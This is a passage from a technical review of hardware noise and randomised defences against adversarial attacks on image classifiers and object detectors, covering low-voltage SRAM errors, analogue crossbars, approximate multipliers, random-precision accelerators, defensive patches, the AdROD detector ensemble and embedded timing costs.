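Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory on a processor chip. The standard cell holds one bit in six transistors (6T) and uses the same wires for reading and writing. At low voltage it sometimes stores or returns the wrong bit. A cell with eight transistors (8T) has a separate path for reading and stays reliable, but it takes up more area. Hybrid memory keeps the most significant bits of each number in 8T cells and the rest in 6T cells. Errors can change an 8-bit number by at most 31 steps out of 255 if five of its bits are in 6T cells, and by at most 63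 if six are.

Moitra and Panda (2020), in *Exposing the Robustness and Vulnerability of Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM Memory Architectures*, used these errors as a defence. They chose the noisy layers by trial:

1. They took one layer at a time and put between one and seven bits of each activation in 6T cells, at a constant 0.68 volts.
2. They ran the fast gradient sign method against each version and kept the split with the highest accuracy.
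3. They shortlisted the layers whose best split raised robust accuracy by more than 5%.
4. They tried combinations of the shortlisted layers and kept the best one.

Errors in the activations improved robustness much more than errors in the weights, and errors in early layers improved it most. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the procedure selected two convolutional layers and one pooling layer, all near the start of the network. Moitra and Panda report 2% to 8% higher robust accuracy without retraining. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 to 2.9 points on VGG19 and by 6.1 to 7.1 points on ResNet18.

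The gain is less certain than it looks. The paper mainly reports the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which also narrows when clean accuracy falls. On ResNet18, the drop in clean accuracy alone would narrow the gap by 6 or 7 points. The paper describes the attack as white-box, but the attacker computed the gradient without the bit errors and took only one step. The same attack was also used to choose the layers. All the results come from simulation, with error rates from a model of a 22-nanometre cell.

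In the more energy-efficient version, the remaining layers use only 8T cells at the same low voltage. Memory built from 8T cells used about 35% less energy than standard 6T memory but took up 30% more area. However, 8T memory can run at that voltage without errors, so the saving doesn't depend on the noise. A smaller version keeps those layers in 6T cells at normal voltage, which requires a second supply line.

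Measurements on real chips suggest that these errors mostly recur in the same cells. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, found that most low-voltage bit errors were persistent and that cells that failed at one voltage generally failed at lower voltages too. The pattern of faulty cells differed between chips. *MoRS* (2021), which models faults in low-voltage SRAM, also describes the fault maps as mostly the same between measurements.

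A faulty cell causes an error only if the bit it returns differs from the one the network stored, so the errors depend on the image as well as on the chip. But if the software always puts each activation in the same cells, the same image will produce nearly the same errors every time. An attacker with access to the memory could map the faults by writing known bits and reading them back, then include the errors directly in PGD.

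Attackers can also exploit low-voltage memory. Moitra and Panda showed that bit errors in a carefully chosen part of the second layer's weights reduced accuracy by more than 60%, while the network remained over 90% confident in its wrong answers. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained networks to tolerate bit errors. With 8-bit weights, the memory could then run at a voltage low enough to save about 20% of the energy, while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

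### Analogue crossbars

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. A crossbar does this with electric currents, in the same memory that holds the weights. Each weight is the conductance G of a small device where a row wire crosses a column wire. If the inputs are voltages V on the rows, the current in column j is

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

because each device multiplies its voltage by its conductance and the column wire adds up the currents. The result is never exact. The wires have resistance of their own, and no two devices come out of the factory quite the same. Both errors are fixed for a given chip.

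Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, simulated crossbars with these errors. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was roughly 10 to 20 points narrower than for the same networks in software. A PGD attack with a budget of only 2/255 still lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 68 to 72 points, depending on crossbar size. The drop was smallest on the largest crossbars, but these also make the largest errors, which probably lower clean accuracy and so leave less for the attack to remove.

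In the same study, PGD images computed on the simulated crossbar did less damage than images computed on the ordinary software network. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so the crossbar gradients were probably poor. The researchers attribute the protection to gradient obfuscation, another name for gradient masking. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), by contrast, reports that attacks are stronger when the attacker knows the hardware. It also reports that crossbars protect less well than other defences, although the protection takes no extra computation.

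Crossbar errors seem to help even less when the network has already had adversarial training. According to *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021), such networks lose more clean accuracy on crossbars than ordinary ones. The errors also made these networks less robust to small perturbations from the Square attack. The errors helped against PGD only when the attack's budget exceeded the training budget, and that attacker did not take the hardware into account. This agrees with the geometry described earlier, since adversarial training flattens the decision boundary and noise helps less when the boundary is less curved.

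### Phase-change memory: a test on a physical chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran attacks on a real analogue chip from IBM in what they describe as the first experimental test of the idea. The chip stores weights in phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline rather than glassy. It has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights, and each weight uses four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones.

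Several kinds of error affect the result. Programming noise is the difference between the intended conductance and the device's actual conductance, and it stays until someone reprograms the chip. Read noise is a random fluctuation in conductance that changes with each computation. The amplifiers and other circuits at the ends of the columns add output noise, which also changes each time. Conductance also drifts after programming, but so slowly that the drift is practically the same for consecutive video frames. In simulation, drift lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while robustness tended to rise.

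The test network was a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, trained with noise on its weights so that it would still work on the chip. It classified 84.3% of clean images correctly on the chip, compared with 88.4% for the original software network. The attack success rate counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, so lower clean accuracy does not by itself make the chip look more robust. PGD, Square and an attack that changes only a few pixels all succeeded less often on the chip than on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, and less often on that accelerator than on either network in software.

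For this comparison, the attacker computed the images for the chip on a simulation of it, which is easier to resist than a direct attack. Lammie and colleagues therefore also built PGD attacks on the chip itself:

1. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar, recorded the outputs, and calculated the weights that best explained them.
2. They ran the image through the chip and recorded the input to every layer.
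3. They put the measured weights and recorded values into a software copy of the network and computed the gradient there.
4. They changed the image along the gradient and ran it through the chip again.

In the weight measurement, each column has 256 unknown weights and 2,000 measurements. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, least squares recovers each weight with an error of about 1/√1,743, or 2.4%, of the noise on a single output. The attacker therefore learns nearly all the programming errors, which are fixed, and only the fresh noise and any later drift remain unknown.

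Attacks built on the chip worked better than those built on the simulation, but less well than direct attacks on the digital accelerator. This is the best evidence in favour of analogue noise, but it isn't conclusive because the procedure takes one noisy pass per step, without the averaging over draws that EOT uses. Averaging on the chip would be slow because each step has to wait for the previous one. The weights also drift in the meantime, though the attacker can measure them again.

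### Which analogue noise mattered

Lammie and colleagues simulated four versions of the chip, with noise on either the weights or the column outputs, and with that noise either fixed or redrawn each time. They adjusted the noise strength until each version lost 5% accuracy. Output noise then protected better than weight noise, and stronger noise protected better than weaker noise. The real chip has both kinds, and its protection fell between the two. Fixed and redrawn noise showed no visible difference in protection.

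The paper concludes that the type and size of the noise matter, but that its location hardly does. Type here means whether the effect of the noise scales with the input, as the effect of a weight error does. But in the experiment all the weight noise scaled with the input and none of the output noise did, so the results can't separate type from location. One way to separate them would be to test output noise that grows with the signal.

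Fixed noise did as well as fresh noise, which is also surprising because an attacker who knows the fixed errors can design the attack around them. The most likely explanation is that the attacks did not fully exploit either kind. If the attacker's simulated chip had different programming errors from the chip under test, fixed noise would have been as unpredictable as fresh noise. In that case, the result applies to attackers who have never measured the target chip.

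Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices improve and designers get better at suppressing noise. They suggest that future chips could keep or add output noise on purpose. The protection would then mean giving up some accuracy on clean images, which a chip with less noise would classify better.

### Multipliers that are inexact by design

*Defensive Approximation* (2021) uses errors that involve no randomness at all. It replaces the multipliers in a network's convolutional layers with simpler circuits that often give slightly wrong answers. A multiplier adds up many rows of bits using full adders, which take two bits A and B and a carry C from the previous position, and should output their sum, A + B + C. The simplified adder copies B to its sum output and A to its carry output. Since a carry counts double, the result is 2A + B, and the error is

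(2A + B) − (A + B + C) = A − C

The adder is therefore wrong by one unit in half of the eight possible cases. Only the mantissa of a floating-point number goes through these adders, so the sign and exponent stay exact. In 100 million random multiplications, the result was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and the error generally grew with the size of the numbers being multiplied. This makes strong matches between an image and a filter stronger, and the network becomes more confident.

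Clean accuracy fell by about one point or less, without retraining. The next table gives the success rates of five attacks, all of which succeeded every time on the network with exact multipliers. In the first two columns of results, the attacker made the images for the exact network. In the last column, the attacker trained a substitute network on the approximate network's outputs.

| Attack | LeNet-5, made for exact network | AlexNet, made for exact network | LeNet-5, made on substitute |
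|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 0% |

These attackers did not have the approximate multiplier. Simulating the circuit took five to six days per adversarial example, so tests with full access covered only two attacks and a small number of handwritten digits. Both attacks still succeeded, but they needed larger perturbations. The average L2 distance rose by 5.12 for DeepFool and by 1.23 for Carlini–Wagner. Misleading gradients probably hampered DeepFool, because Carlini–Wagner should have needed a similar increase if the decision boundary had really moved as far as the DeepFool figure suggests.

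The errors follow a fixed rule, so an attacker can learn them, although the paper calls them difficult to predict or model. Lammie and colleagues argue that an attacker can work out the errors of digital hardware in general in advance, while preparing the images. An attacker who buys the chip can also avoid the slow simulation by running each forward pass on the chip and computing the gradient as if the multiplications were exact. This is the BPDA method described earlier, and it should work reasonably well here because the approximate products mostly follow the exact ones. Simulation is also getting easier. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) adds attacks to a simulator for approximate hardware that can handle networks as large as ResNet-50 in a feasible time.

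In circuit simulations, the approximate multiplier used 51% less energy than an exact 32-bit one and was 71% faster. A multiplier for bfloat16, a shorter number format common in machine learning, saved 60% of both energy and time with no loss of clean accuracy, but it added no robustness. A designer who only wants to save energy therefore has little reason to choose the approximate multiplier.

### Switching precision at random

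Rounding error is also determined by the input, but a system can make it unpredictable by changing the number of bits at random. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) runs each image at a random precision between 4 and 16 bits. Adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another. The network needs adversarial training from scratch, with a new random precision at every step and separate normalisation statistics for each precision. The separate statistics avoid the mismatch that noise inside a network usually causes.

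The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Adversarial training | With random precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.0% | 82.2% | 0.1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| PGD, averaged over all precisions | 51.2% | 60.1% | 9.0 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 54.6% | 7.4 |

There are only 13 precisions, so the attacker can compute the exact average over them instead of sampling. This reduced the gain from 14 points to 9. AutoAttack reduced it further, even though the attacker in that test chose precisions at random and did not average over them. The natural next test is AutoAttack with exact averaging, which would probably reduce the gain again. Any remaining gain could still be real, because the attacker never knows which precision the model will use next.

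Fu and colleagues also designed an accelerator for the method. In simulations of a 28-nanometre chip, it was 1.9 to 7.6 times as energy-efficient as Bit Fusion, an earlier accelerator with adjustable precision, and 1.3 to 2.9 times as efficient as Stripes, another such accelerator. These ratios compare the designs at equal precision, so they reflect the gains from the new circuits and scheduling, not how the defence affects energy use.

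Switching randomly among precisions from 4 to 16 bits takes roughly 25% more energy for moving data and 78% more multiplication work than always using 8 bits. This estimate assumes that the energy for moving data is proportional to the number of bits, and that multiplication work grows with roughly the square of that number. The precisions average 10 bits and their squares average 114, compared with 8 and 64 for the fixed network. Using only 4 to 8 bits would bring both the energy and the work below the 8-bit level, but the attacker would have only five precisions to average over.

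The full method requires a new chip. Bit Fusion handles only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits directly, and runs anything in between at the next higher setting. The random choice needs only about four random bits per image, so even the slowest of the dedicated random-number circuits described earlier would be fast enough.

### When the attacker changes the weights

Averaging over noise is not always the attacker's best strategy. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies chips that compute with light, which also have analogue noise. The attacker flips up to 100 bits in the memory that holds the weights, rather than altering the images. To find the most damaging bits, the attacker computes gradients on the noisy chip. Each gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, and the attacker has a limited number of passes.

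The table shows the accuracy left after the attack on a small CIFAR-10 network, so a lower number is better for the attacker.

| Noisy gradients averaged | 60 passes | 240 passes | 480 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 29.8% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 39.6% | 25.8% |

A single noisy gradient worked best at every budget. The noise was weak, so a gradient from one draw was evidently accurate enough to identify sensitive bits. Averaging three draws would have used up passes that the attacker needed to recompute the gradient after each flip. Someone preparing an adversarial patch offline has no such limit and can use more steps and more draws.

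Stronger noise did not help much either. With 900 passes, a sixfold increase in noise raised accuracy after the attack only from 13.5% to 18.1%, and it severely reduced accuracy without an attack. Changing how the chip stores its most sensitive weights and adding a check that detects altered ones together kept average accuracy on this network at 86.7% after the attack, while using 2.4% more memory.

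## Randomised defences for object detectors

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. An object detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label, and the length of that list may change between noisy passes. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that this makes guarantees for classifiers hard to extend to detectors. The attacks also differ, because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Some randomised defences for detectors combine the lists from many noisy passes into one, while others randomise something other than the pixel values.

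### Missed objects, shifted boxes and false alarms

Suppose a detector's confidence threshold is 0.3 and noise makes each box's confidence vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. A pedestrian who normally scores 0.35 then goes undetected in 16% of frames. If a patch lowers the score to 0.25, the noise lets the detector find the pedestrian in 16% of frames, but if the patch lowers it to 0.1, the noise almost never helps.

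Noise can also raise the scores of the many background boxes. YOLOv5 predicts 25,200 boxes for a 640 × 640 image, so if noise pushes one in 10,000 over the threshold, the detector reports two or three false objects per frame. Lowering the threshold to recover hidden objects also causes false detections.

Position errors matter most for small objects. If a box of width w moves sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the true box is (w − d)/(w + d). A shift of 7 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.93 for an object 200 pixels wide, but only 0.48 for one 20 pixels wide, which is too low to count as correct under AP@0.5. Shifts can also cause errors in non-maximum suppression (NMS). With a threshold of 0.4, NMS removes one of two boxes on the same person if their IoU is 0.45, but if noise reduces the IoU to 0.38, it keeps both and the detector reports two people.

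*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* (2026) measured how noise affected five YOLO models trained on clean images to find people. Accuracy fell moderately but consistently as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 30 brightness levels. Denoising the images and retraining the detectors on them did not always help. The change in mAP@0.5 (AP@0.5 averaged over all classes) ranged from −0.5 points with BM3D, a classical filter, to −3.5 points with a neural autoencoder.

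### Comparing kinds of noise

The patch in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) lowered YOLO's average confidence in people by 0.68. Adding Gaussian noise was ineffective, but a slight blur raised the average confidence by 0.64. Blurring removes fine patterns by averaging neighbouring pixels, whereas noise leaves them in place. However, an attacker can prepare for blurring. Zheng and colleagues found that LGS, a defence that smooths regions with sharp changes in brightness, is easy to bypass with a smoother patch.

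*Evaluating Noise-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Zhen, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, compared four kinds of noise. Gaussian noise has the same typical size everywhere in the image. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, and Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light, so both are stronger in bright areas. For example, speckle of 10% changes a pixel of brightness 200 by about 20 levels and one of brightness 20 by about 2.

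Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy under standard IoU and the highest recall. Zhen also used three stricter variants of IoU, which consider factors such as the distance between box centres and differences in shape. A denoiser did better where the boxes had to fit tightly. Zhen concludes that adding noise takes little compute and is useful for flagging attacks, while denoisers are better for recovering the right boxes. This is plausible because flagging only requires a noticeable change in the output, while recovery requires accurate positions, which noise disturbs. Gaussian noise may have done best because it affects dark and bright patches equally.

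### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, adapted randomised smoothing to detectors. They run the detector on many noisy copies of an image and take the median of each box coordinate, whereas a smoothed classifier takes a vote over its predicted labels.

The mean would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift it far. Suppose a box edge can lie from 0 to 640 pixels and its mean position is 320. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an attack of L2 length up to 0.36, the best available bound for the mean only places the edge between 48 and 592, even if every noisy copy puts it within a pixel of 320.

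The bound for the median depends on how closely the copies agree. For every perturbation shorter than ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the values from the original image's noisy copies:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

With the same σ and ε, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The proof treats "the edge lies to the left of this point" as a yes-or-no classification, so the theory for classifiers applies. If the edge positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the attack can move the median by at most 4.3 pixels in either direction.

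The method treats the class label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its upper and lower bounds are the same. For the position, Chiang and colleagues try all 16 combinations of extreme edge positions and require the lowest IoU with the true box to exceed 0.5. If each edge can move by 4.3 pixels, the method cannot certify square objects less than about 30 pixels wide, even if the median box is exactly right.

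Before taking medians, the method has to match boxes from different copies. If one copy misses the first object, every later box moves up one place in the list, and the median mixes coordinates from different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by location. They also remove most of the noise with a neural denoiser before each pass. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, smoothed YOLOv3 with denoising reached an AP@0.5 of 17.6% when boxes were sorted by confidence, and 32.0% with the grouping and location sorting. Without the denoiser, the best version reached only 9.5%.

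The next table shows AP@0.5 for the best version on three detectors. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under any attack with an L2 norm below 0.36.

| Detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

The attack budget is also tiny. An L2 length of 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 × 640 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The 50 × 50 patch from the earlier example has an L2 length of about 43, more than a hundred times the budget. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Detection as Regression* (2020), one reviewer called the certification rates too low for practical use, and Chiang and colleagues agree.

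They suspect the real robustness is considerably higher. DAG, an attack that targets all correctly classified boxes at once, reduced the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%. However, the attack took only 20 steps and averaged five noise draws per step, so it may have been too weak to show how loose the bound is.

Each image took 2,000 passes through the detector, which would take 30 seconds at 15 milliseconds per pass, a realistic speed for a small detector on an embedded board. Bounding the 92.5th percentile with the paper's 99.999% confidence requires at least 148 passes, because with fewer, the chance that every sampled value falls below that percentile is more than 0.001%. Even this minimum would take 2.2 seconds per frame.

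### Randomly placed defensive patches

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, paste small trained pictures into the image and check how the detector reacts. The detector's weights stay the same. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Run the detector on the original image and find candidate boxes, whose scores are too low to report but still above about 0.05. If there are none, accept the image.
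2. Paste a "canary" near each candidate box and run the detector again. The canary is a picture of an object such as a zebra, optimised so that the detector finds it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses it, raise an alarm.
3. Otherwise, replace the canary with a "woodpecker", a pattern optimised to counteract adversarial patches, and run the detector once more. If a new object appears, raise an alarm.

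The method relies on hiding attacks leaving a low-scoring box around the object. YOLOv8 reports boxes that score at least 0.25, so a patch only has to push a person's score below that. When Feng and colleagues tried to push scores below 0.05, the average patch had to grow from 22% of the object's area to 105%. The software on the board must therefore give access to boxes that score well below the normal reporting threshold.

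Across five detectors and four kinds of patch attack, the combined method had an F1 score of 0.964, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected). It raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean images, compared with 4.9% for the canary alone and 1.4% for the woodpecker alone. At 30 fps, 5.5% is more than one false alarm per second, so a video system would probably need several alarms in a row before acting.

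Processing took about 0.1 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Clean images often took less, because only 15.5% of them contained candidate boxes. A board fast enough for one pass per frame may still fall behind on the frames that need checking.

Randomisation made the defence much harder for an informed attacker to bypass. Feng and colleagues optimised patches for 488 images with full knowledge of the defence. The patches bypassed a single fixed canary on 338 images and a fixed woodpecker on 228. No patch succeeded when the defence randomly chose one of three canaries and one of two positions for it, or one of two positions for the woodpecker. The attacks on the randomised canaries took 906 hours of computing.

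The woodpecker result is surprisingly good for only two possible positions, since the attacker can optimise against both at once without any sampling error. If a patch has a 47% chance of beating each position and the two are independent, about 22% of patches should beat both. The optimisation may have failed even where a successful patch existed. Feng and colleagues also count a bypass as complete only if it works against every pattern, so a patch that works against half of them may count as a failure.

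A patch that only sometimes works is less useful to an attacker in video, because the defence makes a new random choice for every frame. That choice needs fewer than three bits, and none of the protection comes from random pixel values. Blocks of plain noise did not make the detector find the hidden person again, but the woodpecker did, even without overlapping the patch. The pictures are partly specific to one kind of object. With a canary trained for people, the F1 score for attacks on bicycles fell from 0.920 to 0.786.

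### AdROD: new detectors for every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) generates new versions of the detector from random numbers while the vehicle is driving. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, produces up to ten detectors per frame. A patch then has to fool versions that did not exist when the attacker made it. *Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the system detected a patched stop sign in 92% of frames indoors and 98% outdoors.

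Generating every weight would require a very large hypernetwork. For YOLO-small, a compact version of YOLOv5, it would have 635 million parameters, about 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the original weights Θ of each layer and generates a small correction:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

If Θ has b rows and a columns, B is b × 4 and A is 4 × a, so for a 512 × 512 layer the hypernetwork generates 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters, or 40 MB at four bytes each. The inner dimension, called the rank, is a compromise because rank 1 severely reduced accuracy, while higher ranks made the defence less robust.

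Training uses only clean images. It minimises the average detection error of three generated detectors, plus a penalty for correlation between their weights. A stronger penalty made attacks less successful up to a point, but accuracy on clean images dropped sharply, so Wu and colleagues also gave each detector its own version of the image. AdROD divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels in every block in the same order, with a different order for each colour channel. The random vector that generates a detector's weights also determines the order, so each detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled in its own order. The shuffling scrambles the fine detail of a patch but preserves larger shapes.

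The table shows how much each part contributes. Attack success is the share of frames in which the detector misses the stop sign, mislabels it or places its box badly. Each version combines ten detectors and keeps every box that any of them produces.

| Version | Attack success | Clean mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of diversity | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Different weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
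| Different shuffling only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

Shuffling the input of the original detector without retraining made matters worse. Attack success rose from 72.8% to 83.4%, and mAP fell to 13.2%.

### Using disagreement to limit false positives

Keeping every box from ten detectors also keeps all their mistakes. AdROD-I, the mode that runs on every frame, separates hidden objects from ordinary false positives by how much the detectors disagree. A patch usually fools some of them more than others, while ordinary false positives tend to appear consistently. The system compares objectness, the score for whether a box contains any object at all, and combines the results as follows:

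1. It calculates the variance of objectness across the ten detectors at each anchor, a fixed location and size at which they all predict a box.
2. It keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5.
3. Among the less confident boxes, it keeps only those at the ten anchors with the highest variance.
4. It applies NMS with a confidence threshold of 0.3.
5. It merges the result with the output of the original detector on the unshuffled image.

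This raised clean mAP@0.5 from 42.4% to 54.1%, about two points below the original detector, while attack success stayed at 19.5%. Precision was 64.6% (66.6% for the original) and recall was 50.8% (51.5% for the original). These figures imply roughly 8% more false detections than the original.

The limit of ten anchors could become a weakness. Each image in Wu and colleagues' main comparison contained only one attacked object, but several attacked objects would have to share the ten anchors. An attacker might also add a second pattern designed to make the detectors produce different outputs for an empty part of the scene.

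The comparison used images of four kinds of object, with patches added digitally. It gives results as ranges over the patches tested, alongside those of a detector adversarially trained on patched stop signs.

| Target | Patches | Undefended | Adversarial training | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 37.5–85.1% | 9.3–19.0% | 15.3–21.8% |
| Person | 2 | 58.7–68.5% | 64.6–67.6% | 8.8–17.2% |
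| Traffic light | 2 | 44.3–72.9% | 23.4–48.3% | 9.6–20.2% |
| Car | 2 | 86.8–91.3% | 50.4–61.4% | 24.7–28.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD on the object covered in its training and much worse on the others. AdROD's results vary less across objects, probably because it never trained on patches.

### Running the extra detectors only when an object vanishes

AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and size from its recent movement. An object that drives away shrinks before it disappears, and one that passes behind something else disappears gradually. If an object vanishes without either change and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors. It runs them one at a time, accepts only boxes that match the predicted position of a missing object,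 and stops once it has found all the missing objects.

In a test on a private road, Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, but it succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Average attack success was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. Triggering AdROD-II after one missed frame instead of three lowered its average to 3.3%, but then almost every momentary miss by the detector set off the defence.

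The defences were much less effective in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where the camera had a wide view and the sign looked smaller. Without a defence, two patches succeeded on 76% and 72% of frames. AdROD-I reduced these rates to 31% and 22%, and AdROD-II reduced both to 34%. These figures are probably a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar vehicle than those from the private road.

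A car can still stop at a stop sign if its detector misses the sign in some frames. In a driving simulator, the car started braking after at least three detections within a short time, two of them in consecutive frames. With the detector running 20 times per second, neither AdROD mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one because the tracker had too few frames to pick up the sign.

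AdROD-II cannot help with an object that the original detector never detects, because there is no track to lose. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback. Neither mode protects against patches that create false objects.

### Attackers who know everything except the random draws

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew progressively more about AdROD. These attackers optimised patches by averaging the loss at each step over the original detector and either two or ten generated ones, a form of EOT. Patches made for the original detector alone succeeded on 72.8% of undefended frames and 19.5% of frames with AdROD-I. The table gives the informed attackers' success rates.

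| What else the attacker has | AdROD-I, 2 averaged | AdROD-I, 10 averaged | Undefended, 2 averaged | Undefended, 10 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past generated weights | 24.1% | 18.4% | 62.5% | 32.6% |
| The hypernetwork | 25.7% | 15.3% | 62.1% | 22.2% |
| Both | 24.5% | 16.9% | 62.8% | 23.4% |

The highest success rate was only 25.7%, but the attacks appear not to have reached their full strength. Averaging over more detectors should estimate the expected loss better, yet it made the patches less effective. With ten detectors, the patches failed most of the time even against the original detector, which was included in the average. Wu and colleagues explain that a single patch has to hide the object from more detectors at once. That is a real difficulty, but AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors anyway, so patches optimised for two should not have an advantage. A longer optimisation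 with hundreds of detectors per step would be a better test.

In a second attack, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the detectors, to keep the hidden object out of the ten most uncertain anchors. This made the attack less successful. The penalty may add little, because detectors already agree when a patch gives the object a very low score in all of them.

Other evidence suggests that randomness makes attacks harder to optimise but doesn't guarantee strong protection. Zheng and colleagues found that DIFFender, which uses a random image-generating model to locate patches, resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet, which also uses a generative model. Against ordinary hiding attacks, however, the average AP@0.5 for people was 56% with DIFFender and 77% with NutNet.

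### Speed and distance travelled

On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier embedded board, YOLO-small runs at 66.9 fps without a defence. Running ten generated detectors on every frame reduces this to 5.4 fps. A car at 50 km/h then travels 2.6 metres between frames, compared with 0.2 metres without the defence.

| Mode | Frames per second | Distance per frame at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO-small | 66.9 | 0.21 m |
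| AdROD-I, ten detectors | 5.4 | 2.57 m |
| AdROD-II, not triggered | 68.7 | 0.20 m |
| AdROD-II, triggered | 13.9 on average | 1.00 m |

The untriggered mode does slightly more work than the undefended detector, so its higher speed must be measurement variation. Most of the overhead in the other modes comes from the extra passes. Generating the weights for each new detector adds 17% of the original detector's running time, and shuffling the image adds 4%.

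The average for the triggered mode corresponds to between three and four generated detectors per frame. If AdROD-II has to run all ten, its speed also falls to about 5 fps. An attacker could try to cause this by making objects flicker in and out of view. The trigger also adds a delay. With a 30 fps camera, three missing frames take 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 1.4 metres.

On the private road, the patch was most effective between 12 and 4 metres from the sign. At 50 km/h, the undefended detector would process about 38 frames over those 8 metres, but AdROD-I would process only three. If each frame has an independent 31% chance of failure, the rate in the worse result from the vehicle challenge, AdROD-I would detect the sign in all three frames only about a third of the time. AdROD-I did better in the simulation, missing no stops at 40 km/h even when the detector ran only five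 times per second. AdROD-II missed more stops at that rate, because a slow detector also gives the tracker fewer frames.

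## Time, power and engineering costs on embedded hardware

AdROD's slowdown comes mostly from its extra passes through the detector. A simple account for any noise defence separates the cost of such passes from the cost of the noise:

frame time = passes × (base time + noise time) + fusion time

energy per frame = average power × frame time

Base time is the time the undefended detector takes for one pass, including non-maximum suppression. Noise time is the time to generate and add the noise in one pass. Fusion time is the time to compare or merge the outputs of several passes.

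*Overload*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports the base time for YOLOv5s, a compact detector, on a Jetson NX, a small NVIDIA board. TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference compiler, had first optimised the trained network for the board. The median time was 16.4 milliseconds per image over 1,000 photographs of 640 × 640 pixels, processed one at a time. The estimates below also assume an average power of 15 watts and a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second. Both are plausible for a board of this class, but neither was measured in that test.

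### The memory traffic of one noise layer

The first convolutional layer of YOLOv5s outputs an array with 320 × 320 positions and 32 channels. At half precision (two bytes per value), its 3,276,800 values take up 6.55 MB. Adding a random number to each value requires little arithmetic, so much of the time goes into moving the data. How long this takes depends on how the software arranges the work.

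| Arrangement | Extra data moved | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| The convolution adds noise before writing its output | none | 0 ms |
| A separate layer reads the array, adds noise and writes it back | 13.1 MB | 0.26 ms |
| The same, but the noise comes from a table in memory | 19.7 MB | 0.39 ms |
| One operation writes the noise to memory and another adds it | 26.2 MB | 0.52 ms |

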